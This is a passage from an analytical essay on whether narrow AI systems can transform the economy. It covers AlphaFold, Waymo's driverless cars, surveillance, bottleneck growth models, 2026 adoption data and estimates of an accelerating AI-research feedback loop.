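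General-purpose technologies also tend to raise productivity late, after people have improved them and invented other things to go with them. Small effects in the first few years are therefore weak evidence about how large the effects will eventually be.

### Speeding up a science: AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a complicated shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one protein's shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more. Researchers have found about 130,000 shapes since the 1970s, while cheap DNA sequencing has revealed the amino acid chains of hundreds of millions of proteins. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind presented in late 2020, predicts a protein's shape from its chain nearly as accurately as an experiment. DeepMind and a European research institute have since put more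 than 200 million predicted shapes online for anyone to use.

Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that the number of experiments hardly changed after the first big release of predictions in July 2021. Researchers used the predictions to make their experiments easier, not simply to replace them. In the most common method, they fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein and work backwards from the resulting pattern to the protein's shape. This is quicker if they can start from a similar known shape. Before AlphaFold, just under half of the experiments on proteins with no known relative used this shortcut, and afterwards the share rose by 21 percentage points.

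Experiments remain useful partly because AlphaFold's predictions contain errors. Hill and Stein cite an estimate that AlphaFold misplaces about 10% of the amino acids it is most confident about. AlphaFold also tends to predict a protein's default shape, while a drug designer may need the shape it takes when a drug is attached.

To measure the effect on other research, Hill and Stein compared two groups among roughly 550,000 well-documented proteins. About 8% already had an experimental structure, so AlphaFold added little for them compared with the rest, where it added a great deal. After the release, basic research on proteins without an experimental structure rose by 16% to 25% relative to those with one, and by 35% to 40% by 2024. This is good evidence that AlphaFold changed which proteins scientists study, but it doesn't show how much protein research grew overall, because some scientists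 may have moved from one group to the other.

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, report that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimental structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher than a baseline of other structural biologists. Google DeepMind (2025) cites this finding as evidence of AlphaFold's impact, and the Innovation Growth Lab, which published the study, acknowledges the company's support for it. This difference is hard to interpret as a gain for the field, because Hill and Stein found no matching rise in the total number of experimental structures. Productive laboratories may have adopted the tool sooner, and Ampudia Vicente and Richardson tried to control for this but could not rule it out. They also found a modest difference in publications, with adopters publishing 2.5% more papers.

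AlphaFold has had a much weaker effect on drug development so far. An early step in finding a drug is to test whether small molecules attach to a chosen protein. Hill and Stein found no increase in such tests on the proteins that gained a structure from AlphaFold, although their estimate is imprecise and leaves out unpublished work by drug companies. It seems unlikely that researchers had already solved the structures of all the proteins worth targeting, because as many as 4,500 proteins may be suitable targets and approved drugs act on only about 15% of them. Hill and Stein suggest that, besides a protein's shape, a company needs to know what the protein does and whether it contributes to a disease, which biologists are still working out.

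Isomorphic Labs, a drug company spun off from DeepMind that launched in November 2021, is also at an early stage. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs*, a profile from after May 2026, reports that no one had yet received any of the company's molecules and that it hoped to begin human trials by the end of the year. In November 2026, when it announced $5 billion in new funding, the company reported good preclinical results and said its first drugs were still on their way to trials (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

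Other companies' AI-designed drugs have got further. By the end of 2023, 21 of 24 had passed phase 1 trials, according to *Redefining drug discovery*, compared with a historical rate of 40% to 65%. In phase 2, only about 40% passed, which is close to normal. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* convincingly attributes this difference to what each phase tests. Phase 1 mainly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, and AI is good at designing such molecules. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works, which depends on whether the company chose the right protein to target. Both rates come from a small, non-random sample.

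As of October 2026, no drug discovered or designed by AI had full approval in the United States. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, which expects a decision from the US Food and Drug Administration in the first quarter of 2027. BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that in a phase 3 trial the pill completely cleared the skin of more than 35% of patients within 16 weeks, over 2.5 times the rate for a rival pill. How much credit AI deserves is disputed. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* notes that Nimbus, which discovered the drug, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations.

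AlphaFold has reached the lowest of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's three levels if one branch of biology counts as a domain. Its 200 million free structures can't be withdrawn, and researchers now plan experiments around them. But Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's examples of domains are warfare and education. The comparable domain here would be medicine, which AlphaFold hasn't yet changed to that degree. AlphaFold is also far from meeting Karnofsky's first condition, because it does one step of the research and scientists do the rest.

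### Replacing labour in one sector: driverless cars

Waymo runs more than 4,000 driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas and has completed tens of millions of trips. Its software can only drive. If it could drive anywhere, it could replace taxi drivers, and similar software could replace lorry and delivery van drivers.

The best evidence on Waymo's safety comes from a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund. The institute compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles that people drove in the same areas and years. Companies have to report scrapes that ordinary drivers would never mention to the police, so the researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would report, which were 22% of the 736 on record for automated vehicles. On that basis, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million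 miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

The advantage varied by city. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample was small.

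Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, adds two reasons for caution. Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, so its cars were probably driving on slower roads, where crashes do less harm. The human average also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so an attentive, sober driver would be harder to beat. The average is still the right comparison for estimating how many injuries driverless cars would prevent, since they would replace those drivers too.

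Waymo's own figures cover more driving, 271 million miles up to June 2026, all on city streets. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, the company counts 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 841 fewer crashes. It first adjusts the human figure by 32%, because people don't report every minor injury. Without this adjustment, the reduction would still be around three-quarters.

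**The freeway ban.** Waymo has had more trouble on freeways. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) gives the history. Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025 and paused freeway rides in May 2026, partly because its cars had tried to drive through construction sites. It recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to the freeways in July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a closed work zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to overtake highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

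On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an imminent hazard. The same day, Waymo suspended freeway rides in all five markets where it offered them, including three outside California (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Rides on city streets continued. Waymo says that the incidents in construction zones caused no collisions or injuries.

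The ban is consistent with the crash statistics, which describe ordinary driving on city streets. Work zones and police manoeuvres are rare, so they barely affect an average. A lack of general knowledge may also do the most harm in these situations. A person who has never seen the police slow a whole freeway can usually guess what they want, while a system that knows only driving may need to have been trained on something similar. However, people also drive into work zones by mistake, and the department gave the repeated incursions as its reason for the ban, not a comparison with human drivers.

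So far, the effect on transport as a whole is tiny. Waymo's cars covered about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, or 200 million a year at that pace. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo accounts for about one mile in 15,000.

Driverless cars haven't yet reached even the lowest level, which requires a practically irreversible change, meaning one that a motivated group could not undo. In November, a single state agency stopped a whole category of driving with one order. That would be much harder in a country where few people had learned to drive and shops relied on driverless lorries. Driverless transport could then count as narrowly transformative, or more if cheap deliveries reshaped other industries. It could not meet Karnofsky's second condition, because driving is far from most of the world's work.

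### Shifting power: surveillance and autonomous weapons

A government that records its citizens' phone calls has to pay people to listen to the recordings. A million ten-minute calls a day would take about 21,000 listeners working eight-hour shifts. Software that transcribes speech and flags certain subjects could do most of this work with a small staff, and it would need no other ability. Karnofsky suggested that AI could transform surveillance in this way, by reducing the labour needed to interpret large amounts of data, though he added that whether the result counted as transformative would depend on the details.

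Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think that wider use of existing AI for surveillance could permanently change how well authoritarian governments can suppress dissent, even with no further technical advance. They think whether this happens depends more on politics than on technology. Similarly, they think weapons that choose and attack targets on their own, such as drone swarms, could change warfare as irreversibly as nuclear weapons did.

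To change the economy much, a narrow system has to be used widely. Waymo, for example, would have to drive an enormous number of miles. But a weapon, nuclear or otherwise, can change how states behave without anyone using it, as long as rivals believe that it works. Surveillance may have a similar effect, since people who think they are being watched may keep quiet whether or not anyone is listening. Statistics on use could therefore badly understate the effects of weapons and surveillance.

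Claims about the transformative effects of narrow systems are also hard to check. Karnofsky argues from what the technology could do, as do Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone. Neither work measures any effect, so they support only a potential for the lowest level of transformation. Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world* describes a documented case of a government using a narrow system. Dutch authorities used an AI system that wrongly identified an estimated 26,000 parents as having claimed childcare benefits fraudulently. Many families suffered hardship, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021.

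The Dutch system seriously harmed many people even though it had very little ability, but the political response suggests that its effects on power were reversible. A government that didn't have to answer to a parliament or a free press might have kept the system running. This supports the view that politics matters more than technology here, at least for surveillance.

Some people would rank this route above the lowest level. Convergence Analysis imagines a totalitarian state that uses AI to defeat its rivals and then maintains an extremely stable regime. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone acknowledge that surveillance could produce lasting authoritarianism and that autonomous weapons could lead to an unprecedented war between great powers, with effects far beyond one domain. Such outcomes could reach the top level, which also covers the reversal of trends that had seemed permanent. But they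 would need much more than a capable narrow system, including a state willing to use it and rivals unable to respond.

### Whether one technology can do it alone

None of the three cases has gone beyond the lowest level, and history gives some reason to doubt that a single narrow system could reach the highest. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compare the first level with one kind of weapon and the second with electricity, but they have no single technology to compare with the third. Scholars disagree about how much the steam engine, the obvious candidate, contributed by itself to the industrial revolution. The great economic changes seem to have come from clusters of technologies, together with other changes in society. The wave of innovation from 1860 to 1900, for example, combined steel, mechanised manufacturing, electric light, telephones and motors.

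Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone answer that AI is more a method for producing many technologies than a single technology. These include software that handles language, software that interprets images and robots that learn, so AI could supply a whole cluster of technologies.

This is a good defence of the claim that AI as a field could be radically transformative, but not of the claim that AlphaFold or Waymo alone could be. It also isn't enough for technologies to be related. Those of the industrial revolution strengthened one another: steam engines pumped water out of coal mines, the coal fuelled more engines, and railways carried it to the factories. AlphaFold and Waymo's software both use neural networks, but better protein structures don't improve driverless cars. AI technologies help one another mostly through shared chips and training methods, which improve as the field grows. A system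 that was good at AI research would help the others much more, because it could improve all of them directly.

The historical argument is also limited because only two transitions of this size have occurred in about 10,000 years, too few to establish that a single technology could never cause one. A narrow system might also matter through what it invents. In another of Convergence Analysis's scenarios, a narrow AI revolutionises the production and distribution of energy and so ends scarcity and poverty. Even then, people would have to build the motors, factories and transport that use the cheap energy, so the AI would start a cluster of technologies rather than make one unnecessary.

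Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone describe another way narrow systems could reach the top level. A collection of narrow services, like the one that could meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, might together do most of the work the economy needs. The collection would have to be about as broad as the economy, so forecasting radical change by this route requires evidence of progress across many occupations. One spectacular success would not provide that evidence, even if it transformed its own field.

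## Why automating some tasks may change the whole economy little

A narrow system can transform its own field and still add little to an economy's total output. Economists usually explain this by treating production as a chain of tasks that must all be done. If AI speeds up only some of the tasks, the others soon limit how much output can grow.

### The bottleneck formula

The standard way to write this down is a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution:

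Y = ( Σ aᵢ × Xᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) )^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Xᵢ is how much of task i gets done, and the weights aᵢ add up to 1. The elasticity σ (sigma) measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. For example, a builder with unlimited blueprints still needs someone to lay the bricks.

The case where σ is 0.5 and all tasks have equal weight is easy to work through. The exponent (σ−1)/σ is then −1, so the formula becomes

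Y = 1 / (average of 1/Xᵢ)

Suppose every Xᵢ starts at 1, which makes output 1. AI then makes a share s of the tasks free and instant, and the rest stay as they were. For the automated tasks, 1/Xᵢ falls to zero, so the average falls to 1 − s and

Y = 1/(1 − s)

Automating 20% of the tasks gives 1.25 times the original output, and automating 90% gives 10 times. The first tenth of the tasks adds only 11%, while going from 80% to 90% doubles output. A system that automates only a small share of the tasks therefore raises output only a little, however well it does them. Generality matters here because the effect of AI depends heavily on the share of the tasks it automates.

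For other values of σ below 1, output rises by a factor of (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)), as Jones and Tonetti (2026) show in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* This assumes that the people who used to do the automated tasks add nothing elsewhere. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, let all the freed workers and machines move to the remaining tasks, which raises the exponent to 1/(1−σ). The difference is large:

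| Share automated | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, everyone moves | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, everyone moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.10 | 1.38 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| 50% | 1.35 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 720 | 100 | 10,000 |

If all displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, automating 90% of tasks raises output at least tenfold however low σ is, because each remaining task gets ten times as many workers. But an accountant can't quickly become an electrician, so the columns where nobody moves are a better guide to the first few years. All the columns also assume that AI does unlimited amounts of every automated task. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that even full automation could raise output no more than tenfold if AI added only nine times the existing effort on each task.

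Nobody knows the right value of σ for AI. Erdil and Besiroglu use estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for how easily capital replaces labour. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3. They argue that such estimates are too high for this purpose because they also reflect firms' freedom to change which tasks machines do.

### From Baumol to weak links

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol described what happens when productivity grows quickly in one sector and slowly in another. The fast sector's products become cheap and its share of spending shrinks, while the slow sector takes up a growing share of the economy and holds back total growth. Agriculture is the classic example of a fast sector, having become far more productive and shrunk to a tiny part of rich economies. Baumol called the rising relative cost of the slow sectors "cost disease".

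In The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, Ramani and Wang imagine an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. They suggest that if AI made writing 100 times faster, the economy might only double in size. With σ at 0.5 and two equal sectors, the formula gives a similar result, with output rising to 1.98 times its original level.

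*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, first circulated in 2017) applies Baumol's idea to AI. In one example, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Automation approaches completion, yet growth stays steady and workers still earn about two-thirds of all income, because the few tasks they still do are essential and expensive.

Daron Acemoglu also estimated a small effect, using a different method, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of work that AI would take over in a decade by the average saving on that work. If AI took over 5% of all work by cost and did it 15% more cheaply, total costs would fall by 0.75%. Jones and Tonetti report that, by his estimate, AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to growth in total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour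 and capital. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and got 0.7 points. For changes this small, σ hardly matters. The estimate depends on the forecast of what AI will be able to do, and Acemoglu made his forecast before agents could complete two-fifths of a set of real freelance projects.

Jones and Tonetti calculate that making software free and unlimited would raise US output by only about 2% with σ at 0.5, because software makes up about 2% of output. If AI did unlimited amounts of all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy, output would rise by a little under a fifth with σ at 0.3, rise by half with σ at 0.5, and more than triple with σ at 0.75.

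Their best evidence for a low σ comes from computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, the share of income going to owners of computers should have risen sharply. Instead, it rose to only 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%.

Jones and Tonetti also use their model to explain past growth. They estimate that the US would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 if machines had done only the tasks they already did in 1950. On this account, most of the growth came from giving machines more tasks, because machines improve faster than people do. The estimate is shaky because they found the share of tasks automated in each year by asking ChatGPT. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT's answers imply, the minimum gap between how fast machines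 and people improve falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

### Growth when nothing essential is left

The same kind of model can predict explosive growth, which Erdil and Besiroglu define as more than 30% a year. People are the one important input that an economy can't quickly buy more of. If AI could replace them everywhere, extra output would pay for chips to run more AI workers, who would produce still more output. Some of those workers would do research, which would speed up this loop because every factory can use a new idea at once.

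Erdil and Besiroglu consider a case with no new ideas. They guess that the hardware and electricity for an AI equivalent to one worker would cost about $15,000. An economy that invested 20% of its income would then grow by more than 30% a year. The guess leaves out the cost of robots and depends on how much computing a human brain does. If the brain does ten times as much as they assumed, explosive growth would have been unlikely at 2023 prices. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

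The two groups of models differ mainly in whether any essential task remains that only people can do. Aghion and colleagues show that when σ is below 1, growth explodes only if machines take over every task. If σ is exactly 1, automating enough of them can be sufficient. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) finds that a single essential physical task that machines can't do at any price would keep people necessary. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) is more optimistic, finding that under particular assumptions about how data improves AI, the economy gets ever closer to full automation even if tasks substitute poorly for one another.

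According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a model by Davidson and colleagues allows growth to explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads fast enough. Jones and Tonetti simulate two rates of machine improvement. If machines keep improving as they have across American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. (Infinite income means that the model no longer describes a possible economy.) The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) quotes 13% for 2040 from another version of the fast scenario, but forecasts at least 30% by then because its author thinks automation will come sooner.

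Full automation doesn't guarantee explosive growth either. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo assumes that AI can do every kind of work, including physical work through machines. People may keep some jobs that growth doesn't depend on, perhaps in hospitality or the arts. Output then grows at the same rate as computing power, even when AI also does the science. One reason is that Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, whereas in Erdil and Besiroglu's loop extra output buys more computers.

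The last bottleneck could also come from nature. Aghion and colleagues note that the fastest computers became about 10¹¹ times faster between the Second World War and 2016 but economic growth did not accelerate, and that the laws of thermodynamics limit the efficiency of power plants. New ideas may also get harder to find, for AI as much as for people.

Laws and customs can keep a task in human hands long after a machine can do it. Ramani and Wang note that the London Underground still employs drivers, although the technology to replace some or all of them has existed for decades. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such obstacles would last if removing them could multiply a country's output. During the industrial revolution, Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers defeated the ban. These examples suggest that rules can delay automation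 more easily than they can prevent it.

### Why the chain may not stay the same

The formula has a fixed list of tasks, but technology also creates tasks, such as repairing computers. In a model by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that Aghion and colleagues discuss, people invent new tasks as quickly as machines take over old ones, so workers always have something to do. It is less clear that new tasks help growth, because if every task is essential, a new one is another possible bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti therefore treat inventions as new ways to do old tasks. For example, farmers have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and now with a satellite-guided tractor.

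Producers can also reorganise around whatever has become cheap. Baumol's example of a task that never gets faster was playing a string quartet, which takes four musicians as long today as it did two centuries ago. But recordings let millions of people hear one performance. If AI made design and planning nearly free, builders might switch to houses that factories can make with few workers. This is a good reason to expect σ to be higher over decades than over a few years. However, reorganising helps only where a substitute exists, and workers would still have to set a factory-made house on its foundations.

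Other effects of AI don't depend on output growing. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm, because damaging one link can be enough to cause it. In the formula, with ten equal tasks and σ at 0.5, making one task free and unlimited raises output by 11%, while cutting one to a tenth of its former level lowers output by 47%. An AI that was superhuman only at hacking could therefore do enormous damage through the financial system while adding little to growth. Weapons and surveillance can likewise shift power without raising output.

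### Covering the chain with many narrow systems

No single system has to cover the whole chain of tasks. If σ is again 0.5 and no workers move to other tasks, ten narrow systems that each automated a different 9% of the tasks would each raise output by about 10% on their own. Together they would automate 90% of the tasks and raise output tenfold. Judging each system by its separate effect would therefore badly underestimate their combined effect.

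K. Eric Drexler proposed such a collection in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He thought advanced AI could arrive as "comprehensive AI services", a growing set of systems that each do a limited job, such as translating a document or checking a circuit design. Some services would develop and test others, so the set could keep expanding to new kinds of work. He mainly argued that people could have the abilities of a superintelligence without building a single agent with its own goals.

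General language models have become a common way to tie narrow programs together. The model interprets a request in ordinary language, picks the tools, gives each one its input and combines the results. Someone looking for a drug might ask a model to get a protein's shape from AlphaFold, run a second program to see which molecules could attach to it, and write up the best candidates. This combines the model's breadth with the tools' better performance on specific tasks, but the person still needs a laboratory to test the molecules. Ramani and Wang make the same point about research that alternates between summarising papers and pipetting fluids. However fast AI summarises, the next paper has to wait until the pipetting is done.

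Whether a collection like this is general depends on how well it handles tasks nobody planned for. A catalogue of 1,000 fixed services might do most of today's work yet be unable to do the 1,001st task. Despite its breadth, it would rate very low under Chollet's definition, as a hand-coded chess program does. If the collection could build a competent new service from a few examples and at low cost, it would be general as a whole, even if most of its parts were narrow. Drexler's full proposal meets this standard in theory. GPT-6 Astra did something similar on a small scale when it wrote its own route-finding program in the middle of an unfamiliar game.

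Coordinating narrow AI services is also work. A person or system has to break a project into pieces, choose a reliable service for each piece and notice when two results contradict each other. If people keep doing this, coordination becomes the next bottleneck. A general model could take it over, but the economy's output would then depend on how well that model works, and the narrow services would be less of an alternative to general AI than they first appear.

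### Adoption and productivity in 2026

The share of firms that say they use AI varies widely with the question. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% said yes in September 2023 and about 10% by late 2025. The figure then jumped to about 18% because the Bureau widened the question from using AI to produce goods and services to using it in any business function. Use has risen since, especially in large firms. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that it had reached 40.7% among firms with at least 250 employees by October 2026.

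Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, got a much higher figure, 69%, from nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. But the executives themselves used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

Both surveys found small effects. In the Census Bureau's figures for November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of firms said that AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three, or a little under half a percentage point a year. That is well above Acemoglu's estimate and somewhat below Aghion and Bunel's, although firms' productivity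 forecasts aren't quite comparable with estimates of total factor productivity.

Individual workers report larger gains. CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?* cites Census Bureau data in which 55% of workers say they use AI on the job. More than 30% of those users say it saves them one to two hours, and another 30% say three or four. The bottleneck argument also applies within a single office, so saved time doesn't automatically become output. An analyst who finishes a report two hours early may wait two hours longer for a manager to approve it.

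Adoption may also lag behind what AI can do on average because users can't see where it fails. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* compares an AI system to a bridge whose supports are alternately 2 and 8 metres apart. The average gap is 5 metres, but someone crossing spends 80% of the distance over the long gaps, so the average gap they experience is 6.8 metres. A user who can tolerate only 6 metres is right to stay off, even though the 5-metre average looks safe. Adding supports evenly shortens all the gaps but leaves them just as uneven. Showing users where the supports are would let them use the safe parts straight away.

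National statistics are more encouraging than the surveys. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter and was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. Output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. AI can't explain all of this improvement, because the later period began three years before ChatGPT and includes the pandemic. Even if it did, an extra 0.7 percentage points a year would fall far short of explosive growth.

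Labour's share of output fell to 53.0% in the same quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. The share is worth tracking because the models give different predictions of where it will end up. In Restrepo's model, where AI can do everything, it falls towards zero. In Jones and Tonetti's model, it eventually rises towards 100% if some essential tasks always need people. But the share was falling long before language models existed, so its latest low is weak evidence about AI's effects.

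So far, the 2026 figures count against the faster of Jones and Tonetti's two simulations, in which income per person was already growing by 4.2% a year in 2020 and passes 6% by 2030. But the figures can't show whether people will always be needed for something essential, because in the slower simulation growth follows almost the same path for the next 75 years whether or not machines eventually take over every task.

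## How skill at AI research alone could lead to wider capability

A narrow system normally affects only the work it can do itself. AI research may be an exception, because its products are other AI systems. A program that could only improve the training of language models might still produce a model that drafts contracts and proves theorems. If that model was also better at AI research, it could help produce the next model.

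### One turn of the loop

1. A researcher thinks of a change that might make training more efficient, such as a better rule for adjusting the weights.
2. The researcher turns the idea into code.
3. The team trains small models with and without the change and compares them. This takes computing power, and most changes fail.
4. The developer combines the changes that worked and trains a full-size model, which takes far more computing power.
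5. Copies of the new model join the research. They need chips to run on, so a model that uses less computing power per task provides more research labour from the same chips.

People still take part in AI research. Anthropic says that since August 2026 Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development and contributed to more than 90% of it (Infobae, *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA*, 2026). METR examined the company's research in autumn 2026 and concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

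Boaz Barak of OpenAI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, describes the loop with a single number, log-perplexity (also called pretraining loss), which is lower for better models. Clever ideas lower the loss, and better models produce more clever ideas. A system skilled only at lowering the loss wouldn't need any legal knowledge, because the next model would learn law from its training text. The wider capability comes from the data, so the loop would do less to improve abilities that people rarely write down.

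### When the loop speeds up

Suppose AI does all the research and the number of chips is fixed. If software efficiency doubles, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers. Let r be the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Then

time for the next doubling / time for the last one = 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. With r at 2, each doubling takes 1.41 times as much research as the one before, but there are twice as many researchers, so it takes 71% as long. With r at 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research, and twice as many researchers need twice as long to do it. If the first doubling takes a year, these are the times in months:

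| r | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 12 | 14.3 | 17 | 20.2 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 |

In the top row, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months, so some limit that the formula leaves out would have to slow progress. In the bottom row, progress never stops, but the fifth doubling takes 16 years.

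### Estimates of the return

Eth and Davidson (2025) set out this condition in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research organisation Forethought, and argue that r could well be above 1. Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier estimated r at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. Davidson and Houlden (2025) use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle, in another Forethought paper, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* They estimate about a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

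The range is too wide to show whether each doubling would take more or less time than the last. At 0.4, each would take 2.8 times as long as the one before, and at 3.6 it would take 0.6 times as long. Past progress is also hard to interpret, because computing power for experiments grew along with the number of researchers. If some of the progress came from the extra computing power, the return on research labour alone is lower than it appears.

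### Whether scarce computing power blocks the loop

Without computing power to run their experiments, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting. In the bottleneck formula, with σ at 0.5 and equal weights on labour and computing power, even unlimited research labour would only double the pace of research if computing power stayed fixed.

Davidson (2025) replies in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that plentiful labour would let researchers choose their experiments more carefully and run more of them on small models. Each gain in efficiency would also reduce the compute needed for the next experiment. This is plausible for ideas that work equally well at every model size, but some ideas help small models and not large ones, and researchers can only find this out by training a large model.

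In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the trade-off using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they counted research computing power in the ordinary way, they found that labour could easily replace it (σ was about 2.6). When they counted it relative to the size of the leading models, on the assumption that useful experiments have to grow with those models, σ was near zero. The loop could run on a fixed stock of chips if the first estimate is right, but it could not accelerate if the second is. Data from four companies can't show which assumption is right, though the companies presumably know how often their small experiments give misleading results.

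The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR directly compared the costs of human and AI work on one small research problem. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated, very roughly, that each further 1% cut in training time takes a person 16 hours, or about $2,500. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 were noise. The best model was cheaper than a person only for budgets up to about $3,300. All six models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the result describes an early stage.

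### The fall in pretraining loss

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's record of its own models' loss. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know which ones. Loss would fall to that range from 0.76, where the breakthroughs in mathematics began, in five or six months at the new rate, compared with about three years at the old one.

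A feedback loop is one of several causes that would produce a curve like this. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that this ordinary explanation should be the default. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once.

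Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against the computing power used in training. Without that plot, outsiders can't separate better methods from bigger training runs, let alone work out r. Mowshowitz also mentions that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some of the earlier progress and exaggerated the ratio of seven. But it came in 2024, so it can't explain the steep fall in 2026.

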